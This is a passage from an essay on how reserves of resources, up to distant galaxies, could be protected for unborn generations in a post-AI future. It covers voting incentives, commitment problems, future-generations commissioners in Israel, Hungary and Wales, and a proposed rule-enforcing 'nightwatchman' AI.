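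Goldstein and Salib accept that markets can leave an unfair distribution, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct it. They cite an economic theorem that a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with suitable holdings. But newborns start with no holdings, so the state would have to correct the starting holdings again for each generation. That would make their proposal more like a sovereign wealth fund than it first appears.

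They also discuss whether living people would invest for the unborn. Someone who expects to live for millennia has selfish reasons to care about the distant future, but would rather invest in things that nobody else can use. But later-born people gain mainly from discoveries. A newcomer can use a design for a better engine without taking it from anyone, while any energy she uses from a star is no longer available to others.

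Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy relies partly on selectorate theory. A leader who needs the support of only a few people can buy them off with private favours, but one who needs millions of voters finds it cheaper to provide public goods, such as knowledge or infrastructure, which newcomers can also use. They add that voters will demand redistribution if AI displaces their labour, because they don't want to starve.

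This is more reassuring for the first generation to lose its wages than for people born later into a society where nobody dies and couples have few children. If 8 billion original holders share the world with 4 billion latecomers, a party can win every election without any latecomers' votes, so it would have no electoral need to tax its supporters to give latecomers a share.

### Promises that the living can break

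A reserve, a wealth fund and an expiring lease all require living people to leave alone something they could take. The ten-person example shows why they might be tempted to take it. Suppose the ten have set aside 20 units, and everyone knows that Ann will have three children and Ben two. If the ten divide the reserve among themselves, each gains 2 units. Ann's children lose the 12 units they would have received, Ben's lose 8, and the other eight people lose nothing. If each person votes for their own household's interests, the ten vote eight to two to divide the reserve, which is enough to pass even if a three-quarters majority is required.

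Requiring nine votes in ten to change the reserve would make it harder to cut, but would also let any two people block an improvement. If ten children arrived instead of five, the reserve would provide only 2 units each, and two childless holders could block an increase.

Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that explains why such promises are hard to believe. The rich can try to prevent a revolution by promising to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is difficult to take away. Unborn people can't threaten a revolution, so the rich don't need to promise them anything. They can't vote either, and by the time they can, the shares may already be fixed.

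Founders could make the reserve impossible to change, perhaps by having an AI enforce it. This would stop earlier generations from taking later people's share, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the founders' mistakes. Suppose the founders reserved 20% of space for biological humans, and 500 years later most newcomers were emulations. The rule would exclude the people who needed the reserve, and they could not amend it. Goldstein and Salib count the ability to reverse bad policies among the main advantages of democracy. They expect this to matter more in the far future, when people will know less about which policies work and bad ones could last longer.

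Another option is to make the reserve easier to enlarge than to draw down. A simple majority could enlarge it, while taking anything out for existing holders would need nine votes in ten. Alaska does something a little like this by protecting its fund's principal in the constitution but letting the legislature decide each year's payment. A majority might enlarge the reserve too much, leaving resources idle if no children are born, but that seems less dangerous than letting eight people take 20 units from five who can't object.

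Arrangements can also be made to expire so that later people can choose again. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But if a temporary rule ends before later people have agreed on a replacement, the strongest party may take the reserve. An expiry date protects later people only if the old rule stays in force until there is a new one.

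### Guardians for future generations

Someone could defend a reserve on behalf of people not yet born. A few countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, but none of these officials controlled a fund or could veto a law.

Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001. The commissioner could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him delay it. He served one five-year term. Parliament never appointed a successor and later abolished the post. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but a reform that took effect in 2012 turned the independent office into a deputy's job under a general ombudsman.

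The Welsh version has lasted longer. Under a 2015 law, a commissioner advises public bodies, which must take reasonable steps to follow formal recommendations unless they have good reason not to. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. This is probably the best-known success of such an office, but the first minister also objected to the road's cost and environmental damage, so the government might have dropped it anyway.

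Israel and Hungary illustrate the commitment problem, because politicians there were able to remove or weaken the guardian's office that could obstruct them. Three cases are too few to show which powers work best.

A guardian could also vote. If the guardian cast one vote for each of the five expected children in the example, the proposal to divide the reserve would pass by only eight to seven, and would fail if a two-thirds majority were required. But the number of votes the guardian had would depend on a forecast of births, which people would have reasons to distort. Ann could exaggerate how many children she planned to have, and the childless holders could insist that she would have none.

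### Enforcing a rule in other galaxies

A reserve of distant galaxies needs protection from settlers as well as voters. In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stay stronger than any colony the probe founded and enforce a short list of rules. The proposal develops a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement, whose version would stop a colony from seizing resources "that belong to others". An unallocated reserve belongs to nobody yet, so the rules would have to protect it explicitly, or else the nearest settlers could legally take it.

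Forethought accepts that its plan would lock something in. A code that was too broad and hard to update could close off moral progress, while one that was too easy to update would let rogue actors alter it. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could accept changes from legitimate authorities, for example after everyone had voted on them, and might eventually switch themselves off. If they switched off before the whole reserve was allocated, the first settlers to reach the remainder could keep it.

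Amendments take much longer over large distances. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so collecting votes from there and sending back the result would take at least 5 million years. Local votes would be quick, but the first settlers in each galaxy could divide the local reserve among themselves before their children were old enough to vote.
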